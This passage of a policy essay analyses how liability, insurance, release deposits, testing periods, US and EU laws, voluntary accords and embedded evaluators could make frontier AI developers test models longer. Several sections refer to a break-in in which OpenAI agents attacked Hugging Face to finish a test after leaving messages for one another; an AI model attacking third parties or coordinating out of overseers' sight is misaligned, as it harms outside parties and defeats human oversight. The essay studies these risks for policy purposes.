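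In an invented case, a weakness in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $1 billion. The developer could pay at most $1.5 trillion, so it can ignore $850 million of that expected harm. The same weakness also has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a $50 million accident. If a court would add $17 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the developer would expect to pay another $850 million and would have a reason to consider the whole risk.

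This approach addresses a problem that ordinary damages can't solve, but $17 billion is 340 times the actual harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Courts can sometimes consider the harm that might have happened, but nobody knows whether they would accept a ratio this high. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If one expert said 1 in 10,000 and another said 1 in a million, the award could be $17 billion or $170 million, depending on which expert the jury believed.

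The proposal works only if small accidents and catastrophes have the same causes. The Hugging Face break-in is a plausible example of a shared cause, since an agent that attacks one company to finish a test might attack something more important next time. But a model may help someone make a biological weapon without causing a smaller accident first. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, so the proposal would have to require them to report near misses and penalize them severely if they don't.

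### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

A developer can become unable to pay without causing a catastrophe. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed high costs, "potential litigation related liabilities" and its dealings with regulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It had between $50 million and $100 million in assets, CNN reports, and more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

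The lawsuits were not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was losing $8–9 million a month in August. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. The company itself described the business as unsustainable even without its legal problems (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

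In early December the company announced the auction results in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). One buyer bid more than $32 million for the platform, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million, mainly for a licence. Both sales needed court approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December.

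The company had asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If a court agrees, people with old claims usually can't pursue the buyer and have to share what is left of the sale money with other creditors. Bot Mutiny found no explanation in the filings it reviewed of how the company will treat the lawsuits. People with claims who haven't yet sued may not hear about the case in time. The company planned to tell them through blog posts and links in the app instead of by mail, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors*.

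By then, much of Character.AI's value had left the company. In 2024 Google hired its founders and licensed its technology (McKim, 2026, *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*). The deal was worth $2.7 billion, and much of the money went to shareholders. The families who settled in early 2026 had a wealthy second defendant in Google. Later claimants may not, unless they can show that Google was also responsible.

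Larger damages can't deter a company that would never pay them. The two bids come to about $52 million, roughly 0.5% of the $10 billion accident cost in the first example. At that share, the formula gives a testing time of zero. Compulsory insurance could have worked earlier, when investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion. Before opening the service to teenagers, the company would have had to find an insurer willing to cover the risk, and to pay a premium that reflected it.

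### Would insurers make developers test longer?

Insurance can also shorten testing. An insured developer has less to lose from an accident, so it has less reason to test carefully unless doing so lowers its premium. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found a similar effect among American drivers. Traffic deaths rose when laws led more drivers to buy insurance.

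Petrol stations provide a more encouraging example. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) examined leaks from underground fuel tanks in Michigan. The state had paid for clean-ups from a fund whose charges didn't depend on how risky a station's tanks were. After it closed the fund to new claims, owners had to rely on private insurers, which charged less for safer tanks. Leaks fell by more than 20%. So a legal duty to carry insurance probably isn't enough unless premiums fall when developers do more to prevent accidents.

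An insurer has no record of past losses for an AI model released last month, whereas it can inspect a fuel tank and look up how often similar tanks have leaked. Insurers also rely on most of their customers not having an accident in the same year, but a single fault in a popular model could affect thousands of customers on the same day.

Some insurers have excluded AI from ordinary policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. These exclusions leave some victims without a solvent defendant. They also stop developers from getting cheap cover under policies that were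 never priced for AI.

Insurers sell specialist cover for AI, but it is small compared with the possible losses. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla began selling cover for AI errors through Lloyd's of London in 2025. These policies mostly protect businesses that use AI against losses from ordinary mistakes. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, although one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. A payout of $300 million would cover 3% of the losses from a $10 billion accident.

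The founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that tests and insures AI agents, are more hopeful, though they have a commercial interest in the idea. In *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), they point to fire insurers that paid for safety laboratories and car insurers that crash-test new vehicles. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers usually do much less to reduce risk than such examples suggest. If an insurer spends heavily to learn what makes a product safe, its competitors may copy what it learned for free.

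The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with part of this problem for American nuclear power. Each plant must carry private insurance, now $500 million, and if an accident costs more, every reactor's owner has to contribute, for a total of about $16 billion. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, partly because one company's carelessness could hurt them all. A shared fund for frontier AI developers would similarly give companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to object if a competitor cut its safety tests. But the Act also caps what the industry pays, so the public would bear most of the cost of a very large disaster.

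### A deposit on each release

A regulator could collect a deposit from the developer instead of waiting for an accident or a court judgment. The invented developer in the earlier example bears a tenth of the harm. Before the release, the regulator would take a deposit of $360 million, equal to the other nine-tenths of the expected harm from an untested model. Independent assessors would then estimate how much testing and repairs had reduced the danger. The regulator would return the same fraction of the deposit and keep the rest in a fund for victims.

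If the developer stops testing after 2.8 weeks, half the danger remains. The developer loses $180 million of the deposit, expects to lose $20 million itself and pays $14 million for the delay, a total of $214 million. If it tests for 12 weeks, it loses $18 million of the deposit, expects to lose $2 million itself and pays $60 million for the delay, a total of $80 million. Twelve weeks is now the cheapest choice for the developer and for everyone together.

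The difficulty is that nobody knows the expected harm. But the regulator doesn't need to be very accurate for the deposit to help:

| Regulator's estimate of the expected harm | Developer's testing time |
|---|---|
| No deposit | 2.8 weeks |
| A tenth of the true figure | 5.3 weeks |
| Half the true figure | 9.6 weeks |
| Correct | 12.0 weeks |
| Twice the true figure | 14.6 weeks |
| Ten times the true figure | 20.8 weeks |

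An estimate that is ten times too low still nearly doubles the testing time, because the first few weeks of testing remove the most danger. If the estimate is ten times too high, a useful model reaches its users two months later than it should. A developer that loses $50 million for each week of delay would test for only 2.8 weeks even with a correctly calculated deposit, though that is better than releasing the model at once. A rival that also has to pay a deposit may release later too, which would make each week of delay less expensive for both.

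The assessors' estimate of the remaining danger is a more serious weakness. Measuring days of testing would be simple, but a developer could leave the model idle for 12 weeks and count that time as testing. If the regulator instead reduced the refund for every fault that testers found, developers would hire testers who found very little. The regulator should give developers credit for finding and repairing faults, then have different testers look for any that the first ones missed.

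The assessors also need to be independent of the developer. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment on polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their work. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. An AI developer has the same reason to prefer a lenient auditor, although the danger of a new model is harder to measure than pollution.

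The money kept from deposits could compensate people without a long trial. Since 1988, the United States has compensated people for vaccine injuries from a fund financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. However, careful and careless manufacturers pay the same tax, so the fund doesn't reward safety. To reward safety, a fund for AI would need to base each developer's charge on its testing.

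#### Data workers

A deposit based on a model's dangers would not help the people who label disturbing text to train its filters, because they are harmed before the release. A charge on the labelling contract could raise money for them. If OpenAI had paid an extra 10% on its contracts of about $200,000 with Sama, the $20,000 would have come to about $550 for each of the roughly three dozen workers. They took home at most $2 an hour, so this was at least 275 hours' pay. It could have paid for counselling or time off after the work ended.

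The developer should pay the charge directly, since a developer that pays through its contractor may simply demand a lower price. It could receive a refund for limiting workers' daily exposure and giving them realistic time per task. Workers' compensation is similar in that employers pay for injuries regardless of fault, and often pay more if they have a bad record. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi (1989) estimated that the American system had considerably reduced deaths at work. But psychological injuries are harder to count than broken bones and may appear after a three-month contract has ended, so someone independent would have to follow up with the workers, including those who had left.

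### Slow courts, absent developers and missing records

Courts take years to resolve large claims. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil in 1989, and the US Supreme Court didn't settle the punitive damages until 2008, when it cut them from $2.5 billion to about $500 million. OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default when the Raines sued in August 2025. The prospect of a distant judgment can still influence a company's decision today, but it carries less weight. At a 10% cost of capital, $100 million due in five years is equivalent to $62 million now, and an executive who expects to have left by then may care even less. Deposits and insurance premiums are more useful here because the company pays them before the release.

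It is harder to make foreign developers pay, because a court may be unable to collect damages from a company with no local assets. The EU directive lets people claim against an importer or the company's European representative, which works for a business that wants European customers but does little about model weights that anyone can download. The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Someone who retrains such a model and sells it can be liable, but a criminal who uses it privately will not buy insurance. High charges on publicly available AI services could push some users towards models whose developers pay nothing.

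Badly designed rules could also hurt small firms and protect the largest developers from competition, because a company worth $1.5 trillion can pay a $360 million deposit more easily than a start-up can pay $1 million. Weil's idea of tying insurance to dangerous abilities deals with much of this problem, because most start-ups don't build frontier models. But a small company that does build one can cause as much harm as a large company, and its size isn't a good reason to make other people pay for that harm.

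The objection to liability most relevant to testing is that it may discourage companies from writing things down. A tester's message asking for another week could become the strongest evidence against the company in court. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, describes a similar problem after computer break-ins. Some lawyers told investigators not to write reports or recommendations because claimants might obtain them. This reduced the companies' legal risk, but they lost information that could have prevented the next break-in.

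Lawmakers can discourage developers from withholding safety information by requiring test records and letting courts presume against a developer whose records are missing, much as the EU directive does when a company withholds evidence. They can also protect some honest reports. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of aviation rules to a programme run by NASA can often avoid a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI developer could similarly get credit for promptly reporting an unfinished test or a near miss, while remaining fully liable to anyone its model harms.

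## Can law or agreement give every developer the same time to test?

An extra week of testing costs a developer most when a rival can use that week to take its customers. If every developer had to test for the same extra week, much of that cost would disappear. In the earlier invented example, a developer that counts half of all the harm as its own plans no testing when each week of delay costs it $50 million, but plans about nine weeks when each costs $5 million. A common rule could therefore lead it to test for longer, even if nobody at the company became more cautious.

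### What a common rule needs

A law or agreement has to require something outsiders can measure. A minimum number of days is easy to check, but a developer can let the days pass without doing much useful testing. A list of required tests is harder to satisfy that way, though it goes out of date as models improve. Someone also has to check that developers comply, and those that don't have to lose more than they gain by breaking the rule.

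The race experiment described earlier suggests how large a penalty must be. In the group with a maximum risk of 60%, a player facing an opponent who always chose Unsafe could expect 5 points by always choosing Safe and 27 by always choosing Unsafe. A penalty would have to take more than 22 points from Unsafe players on average to make Safe the better choice. If inspectors caught half the offenders, the fine would have to be more than 44 points. If they caught one in ten, it would have to be more than 220, which is more than anyone could earn in a typical game.

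Players in that group did better by choosing Safe when their opponent always chose Safe, even without a fine. So a rule can also work by reassuring companies that their rivals are complying, which gives them less reason to cheat. Published inspection reports can provide that reassurance and partly replace a fine.

The rule also has to cover a company's main competitors. A company that has to wait four weeks while an exempt competitor releases its model is no better off than if it had waited voluntarily.

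### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest rules cover models with systemic risks, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate and red-team them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise more. They normally send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards before release. They also have independent outsiders test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for qualified testers and found none. The 20-business-day figure comes from the code.

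California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and describes outside evaluators' role. New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state later dropped that ban.

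| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Approval needed before release | No | No | No |
| Minimum testing time | None in the Act; 20 business days for most risks in the code | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Depends on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
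| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the thinking behind SB 53. Lawmakers may choose the wrong rules if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives government bodies a way to check it. Lawmakers can then use what the state has learned when they write later laws. Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

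The American fines are too small to change a release date by themselves. By the rough estimate used earlier, a day's delay costs Anthropic between $1.3 million and $6.3 million, so it could pay a $1 million fine and still gain from releasing a day early. But a prosecutor could count several violations, and bad publicity might cost more than the fine. The EU's maximum fine is a more serious threat. At 3% of 2025 revenue, it would be about $138 million for Anthropic, as much as the company would lose from 3 to 15 weeks of delay. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

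Enforcement has barely begun. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, and New York's law had not taken effect by early December.

An early dispute in California shows how hard it can be to enforce a company's own promises. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for hacking, and the group said OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards to keep the model from acting against its users' wishes. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and called the framework's wording ambiguous.

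A developer could use SB 53 to make a promise about testing time more credible. If its framework set a minimum of 20 business days, a shorter test would break the law. But that legal risk also gives companies a reason to promise less time or to word the promise vaguely. According to Singer and colleagues, California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be.

### The White House's 30 days

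The closest thing the United States has to a common testing period is a voluntary government review. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On 2 June, President Trump signed an order asking developers for early access to their models. The final order allows 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

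A full 30-day review would last about 21 working days, slightly longer than the EU code's 20. But 30 days is the most the government can ask for, and a review could be much shorter. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider allowing "up to 30 days" in their release plans.

The order also says that it creates no power to license models or approve them in advance, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains. But that same month the administration asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. Hess (2026) asked in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* whether the review was truly voluntary. A company that depends on the government for contracts or export decisions may not feel free to refuse.

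On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to a framework for these reviews. The administration didn't publish it, so the public couldn't see which models it covered or what thresholds it used, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September.

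Keeping some of the tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them, and a list of dangerous tasks might help an attacker. But the government could publish the length of the review and the kinds of model it covers without revealing the questions. Until it does, a developer can't be sure that its rivals are waiting as long as it is, so the framework provides little of the reassurance that makes a common rule useful.

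### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for a stronger federal system. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None was law in early December 2026.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
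| Approval before release | No licence, and no binding federal safety standards | Required for advanced models | Models must meet government standards |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes, including emergency orders |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| New liability | None reported | None reported | Developers are liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |
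| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican |

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the bills sets a minimum number of days for testing. A licence could still lengthen testing, because a developer would gain nothing by skipping a test if the regulator won't approve the model without it. The developer would also have a reason to start testing early and keep good records. But a safe model could wait months for approval if officials have too much work.

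A regulator could instead have the power to block a model after its developer has decided to release it. The regulator would then have to notice the danger and act in time, so it would carry much of the burden that a licence would put on the developer. Like safety staff inside companies, it would also have to object when the release date is already set.

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to addressing the whole problem. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which matters because the Hugging Face break-in involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release. The act's liability rule also fits that case, since Hugging Face was a third party. The act would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set level of human oversight.

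Most of the bill's rules, however, would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, companies would have until July 2028 to comply with those rules, though the emergency power would begin almost immediately. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

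The bills also leave stronger state laws in place. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored that version, has not formally joined the new one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations had urged the Senate to keep strong state laws and require independent audits. Developers may prefer a single national rule because it is simpler, but one weaker than California's could mean less testing for everyone.

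### Promises without penalties

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies are supposed to monitor models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor to check them again, and have independent board members oversee the results.

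The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Zachary Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more favourable. It calls this move towards self-regulation a positive step in many ways, but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered.

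The administration followed up more quickly than critics of voluntary promises might have expected. In October its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. In early December the six companies agreed to dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

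| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Create an in-house group to watch for safety problems in its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish its plan and timetable for technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance |

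These dates are in an awkward order, because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to finish the standards the auditor will check. Each company also writes its own standards. The audit itself has no deadline, so a company could hire an auditor in December, release a model in January and receive the audit in March.

#### The Paris Call

France organised a broader declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The call contains no deadlines or common limits on risk.

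OpenAI and Anthropic signed both agreements. Google and Meta signed only the American one, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. Neither the United States nor China signed in Paris. A company could give its testers only three days without breaking either agreement. But the agreements could make a later law easier to pass, because companies that already pay auditors have less reason to oppose a rule that makes their rivals pay too.

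### Evaluators who are already inside

A fixed evaluation window matters less if outside evaluators have ongoing access to the developer. In September Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of such evaluators access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. This was the first of three proposed steps. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

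Anthropic adopted the first step without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI announced its own arrangements about a month after Anthropic gave details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describe different terms:

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
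| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | The assessors publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for publication delays |

METR's terms at Anthropic are stronger on paper. People with broad access can notice a problem that nobody thought to include in the agreed scope, such as the messages that OpenAI's agents left for one another before the Hugging Face break-in. The right to ask for delays also matters, because a report published two weeks after a release can't affect the decision to release. OpenAI, however, works with four organisations that have different skills. For example, Transluce builds tools for examining AI systems, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them. Anthropic works with other evaluators too, but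 gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic compares METR's staff with the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is useful but overstates METR's authority, because bank examiners work for a government agency with legal powers, while METR depends on an agreement with the company it examines. The tasks Amodei listed also don't include approving releases. Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would be closer to bank examiners. In either system, evaluators need the developer's staff to feel free to talk to them, and OpenAI's dismissals in October may have discouraged staff from doing so.

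Amodei has since called for laws requiring this access and testing by government agencies or organisations they license. He also wants companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. Lifland supports all these proposals.

Anthropic's record in Washington is less consistent. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on Amodei's call for stronger government powers. But in October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. Six weeks later, Amodei again wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous models,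 both inside companies and at release, through a clear administrative process. A company that wants predictable rules could sincerely support all of this, but the bill Anthropic's lobbyists support will be better evidence of its position than an essay.

### Limiting how fast models improve

More testing time helps less if the next model arrives before anyone understands the last one. Amodei therefore suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and that a government agency be able to lengthen the wait. This would slow a company's own research, which a delay before release would not do.

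OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different limit on the same day, 30 November 2026. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity.

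Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage and record the probability, p, that it assigned to each word that actually came next. (Models really predict tokens, which may be parts of words.) For a passage of N words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2. Perplexity is attractive as the basis for a limit because it is quick to calculate. Before a training run, developers can also often predict roughly how low it will go, so the limit could apply before a dangerous model exists.

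Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with others on the problem, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could stop pretraining and use its computing power for reinforcement learning instead, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text.

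Suppose a model always gives the correct next word a probability of 80% and one wrong word 20%, so its perplexity is 1.25. The developer could game this measure by flattening the probabilities to about 67% and 33%. Perplexity would rise to 1.5, and the model would look weaker, although it would still rank the correct word first every time. An evaluator with access to the model could detect this by adjusting the probabilities back. The shift to reinforcement learning is a harder problem because it arises even when developers don't cheat.

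Perplexity may still be useful as one warning sign among several. As the only limit, it would probably control the wrong part of training.

### Would the companies be allowed to agree?

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed to delay their next models by a month, customers would wait a month longer for better products, and a court might treat the agreement like any other deal to restrict supply. A safety motive would not necessarily protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

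Regulators have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow down. In 1969 the US government sued the country's main carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers that agreed to slow down might also slow their safety work or keep their prices high.

Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. But much useful coordination doesn't require competitors to agree on a date. Each company can decide on its own to wait, and all of them can follow a law that sets a minimum testing time. They can generally also lobby for such a law together. 杨 reports in *特朗普政府即将敲定AI自愿监管框架* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly proposed changes to the draft review framework. Common methods for testing biological or hacking dangers are also much easier to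 defend legally than a shared release schedule.

If companies need to coordinate directly, Congress can exempt them from antitrust law under government supervision. The Defense Production Act already provides some protection for voluntary agreements that the government approves for national defence, and officials used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. So antitrust law is a weak argument against a public rule, even though it is a serious obstacle to a private pact.

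### Rivals outside the rule

A law passed outside China can't make a Chinese developer test a model that it releases in China. It can set conditions for selling the model where the law applies, as the EU does for companies from anywhere in the world, but those conditions have little effect on open-weight models, which people can download from abroad. A strict rule might therefore send some customers to the developers that test least.

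How much a mandatory delay matters depends on how far ahead a country's developers are. If American models are six months ahead and a new law delays every release by four weeks, the lead that customers see falls to about five months. The loss doesn't grow with each new model, because developers can work on the next one while evaluators test the last. A waiting period before internal use sets developers back more, because it slows the research itself.

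A law could also exempt a model if a similar one were already freely available, since holding it back would prevent less harm. But that exemption would have the same weakness as the competitor clauses in companies' frameworks, because one careless release could lower the standard for everyone.

Governments may find it easier to start by cooperating on incidents than on release dates. In a footnote, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to establish an incident hotline with China. A hotline would give the two governments some practice in sharing information that neither would normally want to reveal, though it wouldn't delay any model's release.

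### Who would do all the testing?

The shortage of specialists seems a bigger obstacle than the number of evaluators required. If each of the six signatories of the White House accord had an embedded team the size of METR's at Anthropic, the teams would total 36 people. A team that spent 20 business days on each of six releases a year would be busy for 120 days. But testing a model for biological dangers requires different skills from testing it for hacking, and evaluators who know both AI and one of those fields are rare. Companies can usually pay them more than a nonprofit or a government can.

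Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators. The contributors' careers illustrate how small the field is. One writer has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works at the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. Such moves spread knowledge, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to embarrass it.

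An industry levy could pay for training and higher salaries. 杨 describes a proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop, for an industry-funded regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. The new regulator would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Funding by the whole industry is safer than letting each company choose and pay its own auditor, as the experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat showed. However, the proposal would also let technology and finance companies help set the standards, so the regulator would need enough independence to set standards those companies dislike.

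### Does a common rule protect the largest companies?

A large company can more easily afford to comply with a testing rule than a start-up can. Secrecy adds to the problem, because a small company can't prepare for a threshold it hasn't read. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), Stan points out that the large developers had seen the White House's review framework while open-source developers were largely left out.

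Lawmakers have tried to limit this advantage by exempting smaller firms. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the original FRONTIER Act set different duties for developers of different sizes. But these exemptions can cover a small company with a dangerous model. As with insurance, it would be better to base the duty on what the model can do, and publishing the thresholds would cost almost nothing. A public fund could pay for tests that a small developer can't afford.

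### Is a slower domestic race enough?

The AI Futures Project mainly objects that even a good American rule would provide too little extra time. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day waiting period, starting in January 2027 and applying to every improvement in a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These estimates come from a model of AI progress and are uncertain, and it is generous to assume that the wait would apply to every improvement.

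Lifland believes that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development. The United States is not nearly that far ahead of China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious about a joint slowdown, and then try to negotiate one. If China refused, the United States would resume, but go as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

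He would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block a model until its developer can show that it is safe. A cap avoids arguments over ambiguous test results, which have been a problem for both companies' frameworks and would be one for a licensing authority. But inspectors would have to distinguish AI research from other uses of the same chips, such as answering customers' questions.

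Amodei considers the pause infeasible and undesirable because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay AI's benefits. Lifland replies that the United States could resume development if negotiations failed. That option makes a pause less dangerous, though American companies would still lose part of their lead during the talks.

The two are partly arguing about different uses of time. An extra month would let Apollo run the experiments it couldn't finish in three days with Astra, and a domestic law could provide that month whatever China did. But nobody knows how many months it will take to learn how to control systems much more capable than people.
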